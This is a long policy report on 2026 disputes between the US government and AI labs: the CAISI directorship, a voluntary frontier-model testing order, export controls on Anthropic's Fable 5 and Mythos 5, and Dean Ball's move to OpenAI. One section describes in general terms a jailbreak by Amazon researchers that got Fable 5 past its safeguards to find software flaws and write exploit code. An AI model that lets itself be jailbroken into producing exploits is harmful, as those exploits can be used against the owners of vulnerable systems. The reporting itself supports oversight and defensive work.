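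Afterwards Anthropic called the meeting "a productive discussion" of cybersecurity, America's lead in AI, and AI safety. The White House called it "productive and constructive" and said it had covered opportunities to work together and the balance between innovation and safety. Neither side announced an agreement. The White House also described the meeting as "introductory", which was strange because the government had been using Anthropic's models since 2024, but the description suited officials who didn't want to look as if they were backing down. When reporters asked Trump about the meeting, he said, "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026).

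One administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government", and added that it was working. Another said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models. Both spoke anonymously, but they agreed that Anthropic's position had improved because it had something agencies wanted. Its attempts to repair relations through appointments, such as putting a former Trump aide on its board, had achieved much less.

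### The draft guidance

By the end of April the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies use Anthropic's models despite the designation. A second Axios article, *Scoop* (2026), from April 29, quoted a source who called this a way to "save face and bring em back in." Officials invited companies from several industries to "table reads" of possible wording that could have reversed OMB's instruction to agencies not to use Anthropic. They were also considering an executive order on AI. Trump signed one on June 2, as the Office of Senator Budd (2026) noted in a letter that month.

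The White House said that any announcement would come from the president and that everything else was "pure speculation". But Government Executive's *White House is drafting plans to permit federal Anthropic use* (2026) confirmed the plan through its own industry source. The article also quoted Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency (NSA) who sat on OpenAI's board. He did not think it was accurate to call Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he was uncomfortable that the government was not using part of the nation's capability. His statement carries more weight than an ally's would because he is a director of Anthropic's main competitor.

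The guidance probably mattered more politically than legally. Judge Rita Lin had blocked Trump's government-wide order in March, so most civilian agencies were already free to use Claude, but they had no signal that the White House wouldn't punish them for it. The guidance might have changed very little for the Pentagon, which was still using Claude under older terms and without the latest updates. According to one source, both sides considered those terms too restrictive. Amodei and Hegseth still disagreed about "all lawful purposes".

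### Collin Burns's four days

Burns was a researcher with no known background in politics. At OpenAI he had worked on how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, and he joined Anthropic's technical staff in December 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. The Commerce Department then picked him to run CAISI, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a report for the conservative Daily Signal that does not name the official who made the choice.

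He started on Monday, April 20, and was asked to resign that Thursday afternoon. The fullest account is the Washington Post's, excerpted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). It relies on people who spoke anonymously about private conversations and said the White House had pushed him out. Two of them said officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, and one of the two added that some senior White House figures had not heard about his selection in advance.

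The Commerce Department gave a different account of Burns's removal. In its version, reported in Mitchell's article that Thursday, the department itself chose someone else while Burns was still "in the onboarding process", so he never really held the job. A department official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

The Post's version is more likely. "Onboarding" could describe a director in his first week, since new employees spend their first days on paperwork, but nobody would have needed to ask Burns to resign if he hadn't started the job. According to a note on Mitchell's article, it originally described Burns as leaving CAISI, which is closer to the Post's account. The department's statements also do not explain why it would recruit a director, let him move to Washington and then change its mind within four days.

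Dean Ball, who had left the White House the previous summer and had not yet joined OpenAI, wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country, and that his country had rewarded him with "a punch in the face." He thought Burns had obviously lost the job because of his association with Anthropic, and called the decision a "dumb but predictable own goal." Ball was inferring this from outside the government, though the Post's anonymous sources support it.

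The timing was also odd, because Trump told CNBC that same week that Anthropic was "shaping up" and could be "of great use". If the White House objected to Anthropic as a company, it did so just as the president and his chief of staff were becoming friendlier to it. Either different people were responsible for the objection and the friendlier stance, or officials were willing to buy Anthropic's model but not to let a former Anthropic employee judge it.

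### What the ethics rules required

No federal conflict-of-interest rule barred Burns from the job. If he had kept his Anthropic shares, section 208's limits on financial conflicts would have severely restricted his work, because even testing a competitor's model can affect Anthropic's value. Ball said Burns gave up the stock, which would have removed most of that problem.

Under federal ethics regulations, officials should also normally stay out of any matter in which an employer they left within the past year is a party, if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality. The agency can still authorise them to take part when the government's need outweighs that concern. The ethics pledges of Trump's first term and of Biden's would have extended the period to two years, but Trump had not issued a new one.

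Burns would have had to leave CAISI's testing agreement with Anthropic, and probably every test of a Claude model, to somebody else until about April 2027. He could have designed general testing methods, which don't involve a specific company. He could also have overseen tests of OpenAI's models, since he had left OpenAI more than a year before.

Neither the Commerce Department's statements nor the anonymous explanations that Slashdot and MeriTalk relayed mention recusal or any other ethics rule.

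### A conflict of interest or a political feud

The case against Burns is stronger than his defenders acknowledged. Recusal would have kept him, the director of the testing centre, away from the model that most worried the government that month, and his staff would still have had to report on his former colleagues' work.

Two months later, after the Commerce Department put Anthropic's models under export controls, the company defended itself by saying that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. If Burns had been in charge of CAISI, a rival or a hostile official could have immediately dismissed that finding, even if Burns had played no part in the tests, so Anthropic itself may have been better off with a director who had never worked for the company.

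Such suspicions were already public. On April 17, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Jason Matheny, a senior technology adviser to Biden, had brought in staff who pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and these staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor. Nothing suggests that the article influenced the decision about Burns, but he would have faced similar accusations.

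In April 2026, however, CAISI tested models under voluntary agreements and could not fine a lab or stop a release, so "regulator" is too strong a word for it. The Commerce Department assigned it to develop ways to evaluate models and to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Biased tests could still have reassured officials about a dangerous model or alarmed them about a competitor's, but Burns would have had much less power to favour a company than someone who grants licences.

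The way Burns lost the job also fits poorly with a concern about ethics. His employer was on his public LinkedIn profile. An ethics office that saw an unmanageable conflict would normally raise it before he gave up his stock and moved, and offer him terms for staying out of Anthropic's business. The administration let David Sacks serve as AI czar while he and his firm kept hundreds of technology investments. Their roles differed, since Sacks was a temporary adviser and Burns was to run a testing centre, but the size of the conflict is still a poor explanation for the difference in treatment.

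A simpler explanation is that the Commerce Department appointed Burns without consulting officials who would object, and they cancelled the appointment when they found out. According to MeriTalk's summary of the Post's report, the White House acted after it "realized" where Burns had worked. The removal would then reflect poor coordination as much as a feud, although such careful coordination would have been unnecessary if Anthropic had been on good terms with the White House.

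Burns's removal was thus a result of the quarrel, not a cause of it. It doesn't seem to have made relations with Anthropic much worse either, since the White House was holding its table reads less than a week later.

The harm to the government is harder to judge, because Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, was a serious appointment. He ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, where he oversaw ten national laboratories and had a part in the department's AI investments, according to MITRE, the research nonprofit where he later led 1,100 staff. ExecutiveGov reported that he was already advising the deputy commerce secretary when he got the job. He knew far more than Burns about running a scientific agency, but he lacked recent experience inside a frontier lab, where people learn how developers train a model and where its weaknesses are likely to be. Few people have that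 experience, and most of them would have to take a large pay cut to work for the government. Some will presumably remember what happened to Burns, though there is no evidence yet that anyone has turned down a federal job because of it.

Fall, an experienced manager, might have been the better choice if he had stayed, but he resigned on July 20, after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, quoted a Commerce official as saying that Fall's appointment "was always intended to be temporary". But when the department announced the appointment in April, it called him the "next Director", promised "scientific leadership" and did not mention a short term. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head while the department looked for a successor. The centre still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

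## May to July 2026: federal model testing and export controls on Anthropic's models

In May 2026 Trump's officials argued over whether the government should examine frontier models before their public release. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that made such examinations voluntary. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to switch both off for everyone. The controls lasted until June 30.

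### From Wiles's statement to a signed order

Because of Mythos, many officials believed the government needed early access to powerful models. Axios reported that by the first week of May the White House was considering a working group of officials and technology executives to design a vetting process, and had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its early plans. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to have the power to block them. That week, the Commerce Department also announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

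On May 6 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a much stricter approach, in which companies might release models only once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market, so the comparison implied a federal veto over new models.

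The same day, Susie Wiles, then chief of staff, posted on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". According to Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026), people were asking whether the White House would screen models and whether it would make peace with Anthropic, and her phrase could reassure on either point. But The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) reported that she also wanted "the best and safest tech" deployed quickly. That would require somebody to judge which technology is safest, so she had not ruled out testing.

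David Sacks, who had stopped being AI czar in March, argued that Chinese and other developers would have models with advanced hacking abilities within six months. He wanted America to strengthen its computer systems and not constrain its own labs (Tech Policy Press). He was right that federal testing can't stop a Chinese lab. But early access to American models is also one of the best ways to find the flaws in computer systems that need fixing, so testing conflicts with his plan less than he suggested.

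The order stalled while officials argued. On May 19 the White House showed companies a draft that asked developers to submit certain models for review at least 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Ninety days is a long wait in an industry where OpenAI had matched Mythos within about a month. Trump planned to sign the order on May 21, but postponed the signing after speaking with Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta between the previous night and that morning. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said Trump "just hates regulation" and the order was "just something doomers wanted".

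Trump said publicly that he postponed the order because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China (Burg (2026), in *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI*). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both favoured voluntary vetting, so the industry was not united against the draft. A former official helped to defeat it two months after giving up his post.

### The text of the order

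Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to a "covered frontier model", one whose cyber abilities exceed a threshold set by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). Before setting it, the director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), among others.

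Under Biden's order, a company could work out for itself whether it had used enough computing power to fall under the reporting rule. Trump's order relies instead on what the model can do. Capability is a better guide to danger than computing power, but the benchmark is classified, so a developer may have to ask the government whether its model qualifies. The tests cover hacking, but not biological weapons or a model's ability to escape human control.

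The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the industry, in which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access.

If a lab planned to give a model to banks on October 31, for example, the government could start examining it on October 1. The public might wait much longer, because the order sets no limit on the time between the partners' access and a general release. The cut from 90 days to 30 therefore helps the labs less than it seems to.

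The order contains no penalty for a developer that refuses to take part. Section 3(c) prevents officials from using the testing section as authority to require a licence or other permission for releasing models, but it doesn't stop a department from relying on some other law. Sacks praised the order because it "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), but that overstates the protection.

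Under the order's sections on defence, the Treasury was to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would share newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs. CISA was to help smaller operators, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get better security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Commerce Department had only a consulting role in the testing framework, through the head of NIST, and the order didn't mention CAISI.

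### OpenAI's policy paper and Altman's praise

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) the same day. The plan called the order "an important step forward" but proposed a quite different system, which would need an act of Congress.

| | Trump's order | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Main testing body | The NSA sets the threshold, and designs the framework with the Treasury and CISA | CAISI, as a permanent body whose director reports to a cabinet member |
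| Risks | Hacking | Hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and AI that speeds up its own development |
| Must a lab take part? | No | Yes, for the most capable models, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise |
| Can the testers block a release? | No | No, but the lab must publish the findings and its response |
| If the tests run late | No rule | The lab may release the model without penalty |
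| State laws | No provision | Federal law would override state laws on frontier safety |

OpenAI also wanted yearly independent audits of large developers and a ban on federal agencies using unevaluated frontier models. It had become much more open to regulation since March 2025, when it asked for testing to stay voluntary, but it still wanted protection from state laws in return.

Sam Altman nevertheless wrote on X that the order "gets the balance right". He visited the White House on June 3, during a week of meetings with officials and leaders of both parties. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, told Politico that the company was pleased with the order but would press Trump to give the evaluations to CAISI, which he said already had "sophisticated testing" and close relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. He also wanted clear criteria for when a model reaches the threshold, according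 to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

The case for CAISI is that a civilian centre can publish its findings and build expertise in risks other than hacking. The NSA knows much more about hostile intelligence services, and its tests lose value if developers can train for them. OpenAI also had a business interest in testers who knew the company and couldn't stop a release. Without a veto, the system would depend on bad publicity to restrain a developer that ignored a worrying result.

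Anthropic was willing to go further. In a statement ten days later, after the government had blocked one of Anthropic's releases, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The directive of June 12

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Classifiers blocked dangerous requests to Fable 5, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

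Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way around such safeguards, that got Fable to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. Then, on June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the discovery on an unrelated call with White House officials, who encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, but stressed that the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models worried him. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) bases this account on sources familiar with Amazon.

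The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. In a letter Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company would need a licence before providing either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain the danger.

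The ban applied inside the United States, including to Anthropic's foreign employees, because the "deemed export" rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in America as exporting it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for all customers by 10 p.m. Its older models stayed available.

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company that it needs a licence without writing a rule for the whole industry. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's client guide, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he cited two powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, allows a licence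 requirement when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Both uses were new. Biden's diffusion rule had covered model weights, but users of Fable sent text to Anthropic's computers and got text back, without ever receiving the weights. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it didn't already have that power.

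The military intelligence rule was also an odd basis for a worldwide ban. Mayer Brown thought the public record supported the worry about hostile intelligence services, but found no precedent for applying the rule to all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's powers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

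Two House Republicans, including Jay Obernolte, and two House Democrats wrote to Lutnick on June 18. They asked whether the department had followed the required consultation and notice process and whether it had tested other models against the same standard, according to *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office.

### The jailbreak and the loss of trust

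Lutnick gave no reason for the directive, and Sacks offered its fullest public defence. On June 13 he wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had reported a jailbreak, that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the model or withdraw it, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the administration acted only after this refusal, and did so "reluctantly". He accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety after lobbying for the government to treat Mythos as a cyberweapon. He also denied that the directive was linked to the company's earlier disputes with the administration (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026)).

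Sacks said he believed this after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account was partly second-hand. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that before the ultimatum, officials had given no sign that they considered Fable's export a security threat. Ninety minutes was hardly enough time to build and test a repair. But Amodei could have withdrawn the model for a few days while his staff investigated, and Anthropic had good reason to do so, since it had called Mythos too dangerous for the public.

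The argument about trust began before Fable existed. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos. The Washington Post reported that the company later told them it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Other reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

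According to the Post, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. If so, the jailbreak gave officials an opportunity to impose controls that some of them already wanted. An unnamed person told Semafor that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

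Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak had revealed nothing special. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, which security staff do every day. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that if officials recalled every lab's products over narrow jailbreaks, almost all new releases would stop.

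The company's later tests supported this. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, and Amazon and the government could check the claim because they had the original report. If a Chinese model could already do the same work, withholding Fable from foreigners because of this jailbreak protected very little.

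The government has a better argument about future jailbreaks. Lawfare pointed out that only Fable's safeguards kept its users from the abilities of Mythos 5, so a universal jailbreak would give everyone those abilities. Anthropic thought someone would probably find one eventually. That risk justifies close monitoring, a plan for quick withdrawal, and perhaps a later launch. It doesn't explain why June 12 was an emergency, or why the controls applied to only one lab when Jassy had warned about all of them.

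### The G7 summit

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met at Evian in France three days after the directive. The other six governments were "quite annoyed and upset", Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026). Many had been trying to obtain Mythos to protect their own networks, and an American official had now cut off their citizens within hours.

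French President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that Washington recognised the danger of frontier models, but described its reaction as "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI companies might lose value if their government could switch off foreign access at will, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed (Newsday (2026)). He also explored ways to give Europeans access through trusted partners.

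At the meeting with technology executives on June 17, Altman sat beside Trump, while Amodei sat across the room beside Macron. Altman called for an international forum to agree on testing standards. Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". The talks produced no binding commitments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

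### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, but the first talks ended without a deal. Co-founder Tom Brown then took a leading role, meeting Lutnick and others, while Amodei stayed in the background. Fortune (2026) cited anonymous people familiar with the talks who said this reduced the friction. Lutnick addressed his next letter to Brown, which fits their account.

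In that June 26 letter, Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and also let Anthropic's foreign employees use it. The export controls on Fable stayed in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, after nearly three weeks offline.

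Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it also interrupted more harmless programming work. Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune (2026)). In his letter he recorded Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, deal with them and work with the government. Anthropic described its promises in more detail:

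- government testers would get earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them;
- Anthropic would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- it would provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint research;
- it would work with other labs on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Much of what Anthropic promised resembled the voluntary framework in the June 2 order or built on testing the company already did, so it could reasonably say it had given up little. But it made these promises while the government was keeping its best product off the market, which makes it hard to call them voluntary.

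OpenAI made a similar concession without receiving such a letter. On the day Lutnick partly released Mythos, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). It said this was a short-term step taken at the government's request. Nothing in the order obliged it to agree, but Anthropic's experience had shown what a dispute might lead to. Dean Ball, who joined OpenAI that summer, argued that the order amounted to compulsory licensing. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warned in July that officials could use approval of AI models to punish companies they disliked.

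### Influence moves to Lutnick

Sacks's departure in March had already weakened the Silicon Valley group in the White House. On June 6, Sriram Krishnan announced that he would leave too, according to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). The most urgent question was now whether to stop a particular model, and neither they nor their successor, Ryan Baasch, could sign an export order.

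Sources told Axios that Lutnick had previously been out of favour for straying from the agreed message in television interviews and for not fully understanding his department's powers. The letter to Anthropic restored his standing. Chris Fall, then director of CAISI, held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick negotiated abroad, so the Commerce Department gained a much larger role than the June 2 order had given it.

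Bessent's influence also grew, and one source called him "the more reasonable actor" compared with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Trump was involved in the decision along with Lutnick and Bessent. PBS reported that he agreed with the concerns before his team imposed the restrictions.

The departures are therefore only a partial explanation. Krishnan was still in his job on June 12, and Sacks had been able to stop an executive order with a phone call three weeks earlier. There is little reason to think Sacks would have prevented the directive if he had been working full-time, since he defended it publicly the next day.

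## June to August 2026: OpenAI hires Dean Ball and White House officials object

Dean Ball worked in Trump's White House for a few months in 2025 and helped write the AI Action Plan. On June 18, 2026, six days after the Commerce Department put Anthropic's newest models under export controls, he announced that he was joining OpenAI. By the end of August, a senior Pentagon official had publicly called him an idiot, David Sacks had asked whether he was trying to tilt regulation in his employer's favour, and anonymous officials had told the New York Post that OpenAI was endangering its relationship with the government by employing him. Officials who complained about Anthropic's staff in 2025 had objected to people who had worked for Biden, but Ball had worked for Trump, so party loyalty can't explain the reaction to him.

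### A White House adviser who went back to writing

Ball writes Hyperdimensional, a newsletter about AI policy. Before entering government, he held fellowships at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, and at Fathom, an organisation that promotes private oversight of AI. He was senior policy adviser for AI and emerging technology at OSTP and also advised the National Science Foundation, according to a biography from the Foundation for American Innovation (2026), the think tank he joined afterwards. The Revolving Door Project says he worked at OSTP from April to August 2025.

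Lawfare interviewed Ball on his last day at the White House. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, a podcast recorded after he left, he said that working there had taught him little about what goes on inside the frontier labs.

That September he told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a popular podcast, that he was sceptical of regulation and optimistic about technology but still worried about the future. He mainly feared that society would lock itself into a bad arrangement while trying to control AI, and so bring about the outcome it wanted to avoid.

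### The job and the right to disagree

OpenAI created a team for Ball called Strategic Futures. He started as its head on July 6, reporting to Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer. In his announcement, *That Untravell'd World*, published in Hyperdimensional, Ball said the team would work on catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems), AI's effect on jobs, and the relationship between frontier labs, governments and society. It would draft proposals for legislation and rules for OpenAI, and work closely with the technical staff, the lawyers, and the national security and global affairs teams.

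Ball had long believed that the labs would shape, or even make, some of the most important decisions about how to govern AI. He had come to think that he couldn't take this idea further from outside the labs, and had been considering a move to one for a few months when OpenAI approached him.

Ball kept his newsletter, his X account and a book due from Penguin Press in 2027, and nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit what he wrote in them. He could publicly disagree with the company and its leaders, and he wrote that he would not have taken the job otherwise. He made exceptions for lawsuits involving OpenAI, future products and other confidential plans. He also expected to adjust his tone to the new role, as he had when he entered and left government, but said this would be his own decision.

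Kwon seemed comfortable with disagreement. "We won't always agree on everything, which is a good thing," he told Axios in a statement (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). Axios treated the hire as a gain for a company that had so far handled Washington better than its competitors.

The arrangement was riskier with Ball than it would have been with most employees. If an engineer at OpenAI criticises the president's AI policy, few people will take it for the company's view. But Ball's private writing covered nearly the same ground as his job, including how the federal government should treat frontier labs. OpenAI could truthfully say that it hadn't approved a post, but it had given up the power to stop one, and an official who disliked the post could still blame the company.

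Federal ethics law gave officials little to object to. Section 207 does not restrict Ball over the Action Plan, because the plan was a general policy. If he counted as senior staff, he could not ask anyone in the Executive Office of the President for official action on OpenAI's behalf until August 2026, a year after he left government. That restriction would have covered his first few weeks at OpenAI, but the law does not normally forbid writing for the general public.

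### What Ball had already said about the administration

OpenAI knew when it hired Ball that he had criticized the administration. In February 2026, when Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Ball called the move "a psychotic power grab" and "almost certainly illegal", according to SmarterX, which publishes research and a podcast on AI in business. Ball published an essay on the dispute, *Clawed*, in early March and later signed a brief for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

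So far, a judge in California has struck down one designation and the appeals court in Washington has upheld the other. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo behind the designations, was unlikely to see the word "psychotic" as a legal criticism.

Ball's other main complaint was about who decides when a model is released. In the spring, the White House had pressed Anthropic over who could use Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Ball, then still described as a former White House adviser, calling the result an "informal, highly improvised" form of licensing. The article took a milder view, arguing that companies shouldn't decide alone what happens to models that matter for national security, but that officials were acting without clear thresholds or any specific authority to block a release. Anthropic could have refused, but that would have worsened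 a relationship that was already poor.

Ball went further in June on *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, the episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast where he announced his move. He objected to the administration's decision to classify its testing procedures and concentrate oversight in the intelligence agencies. *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported his warning that this could lead to "very scary outcomes".

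### The essay of June 26

Ten days before he started at OpenAI, Ball published his longest criticism of the administration, *What Should Be Done*, in Hyperdimensional. That same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of approved partners, at the government's request. The essay lists what Ball called "35 thoughts". SmarterX described them as recommendations, but many only describe the situation. Ball wrote at the top that nothing in the essay was OpenAI's view, official or unofficial.

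He began with the June 2 executive order, which set up voluntary testing of frontier models. He had argued when Trump signed the order that it really created compulsory licensing, and he now wrote that events had proved him right. The table compares four of his claims with what happened.

| Ball's claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| The order created a licensing system in practice | He was right about the effect, but the order was not the cause in Fable's case. The Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic. |
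| Nobody, including the administration, knew what a lab had to do to get approval | This was largely true. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did not explain the danger, and the benchmark for models covered by the order is classified. |
| Until a safety standard existed, the government would refuse every request for a general release | This was wrong within days. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. |
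| Nobody he knew in the administration had frontier AI experience | This is hard to check, because it depends on whom he knew. Collin Burns had such experience, and lost his post at CAISI after four days. |

Ball also wrote that the rest of CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the time since Mythos appeared, and could not talk to other agencies. If so, the order can't have covered everything, because Chris Fall, the centre's director, took part in the technical talks with Anthropic that June.

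In the most personal passage, about his former colleagues, Ball wrote that some officials and outside allies had spent a year "singing a lullaby" about the risks of frontier AI. He cited a draft executive order, leaked about seven months earlier, that dismissed the danger of a catastrophe as a "purely speculative suspicion". He wrote that these people had thought state laws requiring labs to disclose their safety plans were a bigger threat than an AI catastrophe.

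Ball did not say whom he meant. The description fits Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in October 2025 and was central to the campaign against state AI laws. Sacks may well have taken it personally.

The essay was kinder to the administration than these passages suggest. Ball wrote that officials' worries about security were legitimate and that something had to be done. He thought it wrong to blame the administration as a whole, since most of the people now making decisions had not worked on AI a year earlier and had inherited bad advice. Officials probably still disliked being described as inexperienced. Ball also rejected the argument, which he attributed to the investor Marc Andreessen, that people who warned about AI had caused the government's reaction. He thought progress in AI had caused it.

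### Private auditors in place of government testers

Ball's own plan would have given the administration a smaller role. California, New York and Illinois already required frontier labs to publish safety frameworks describing how they test for dangers and respond to them. Ball wanted Congress to require this nationally. The government would license private auditors, much as it does in accounting, to check whether each lab followed its framework.

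A lab that passed would get a certificate. Congress could require certificates, or reward certified labs with protection from some lawsuits or a chance at federal contracts. Ball thought even a voluntary certificate would matter, because insurers and large companies would avoid a lab without one.

He gave three main reasons for using private bodies. They could pay enough to attract technical experts, and buy computing power quickly. They could invent new kinds of audit, such as continuous checks done partly by AI. Foreign governments would also trust them more than a US government agency, and that trust might spare American labs some regulation abroad. The intelligence agencies would keep testing models for the threats they knew most about, such as foreign hackers who target the labs.

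The auditors would examine the whole company, not only the models it releases. If a lab promises to test each new model for dangerous abilities before letting it write code for the next one, an auditor with access to the lab's records can check whether it did, while a government tester who sees only finished products can't. Ball also argued that thresholds based on a model's features go out of date quickly, because the computing power needed to produce a given ability falls every few months.

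Ball set out most of this plan in April 2025, so he can show that he did not devise it for OpenAI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify labs that volunteer. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified lab's model could not sue the lab. Ball's plan also differs from the one OpenAI published on June 2, 2026, which gave the testing to CAISI, although OpenAI's plan included yearly independent audits as well.

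The audit scheme would still suit the labs, because auditors would at first check each company against its own rules, and the certificate might protect it in court. Ball called the objection to self-written rules legitimate, but answered that nobody yet knew how to write excellent ones, that the labs were best placed to try, and that there wasn't much time.

His case against delay also matched the labs' commercial interests, so a sceptical official could fairly call it the industry's case, though that doesn't make it wrong. The labs recover much of the cost of training a model in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up, so each week of waiting is expensive. The companies building data centres had also assumed they could sell to the whole world, not just to a hundred approved American customers. Ball feared that investors might panic and that the damage could spread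 to the energy and manufacturing firms that supply the industry.

### The July argument over Chinese models

Ball's first public fight as an OpenAI employee was over Chinese open-weight models. By July, these models were good enough that the administration was unsure how to balance competition against security. Ball predicted on X that the administration would eventually decide that creating regulatory risk around Chinese models was "their best strategy", according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

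Regulatory risk is the chance that something lawful today will get a company into trouble with its regulator later. It is a tempting way to discourage American companies from downloading models published in China, because export controls only cover technology leaving the United States.

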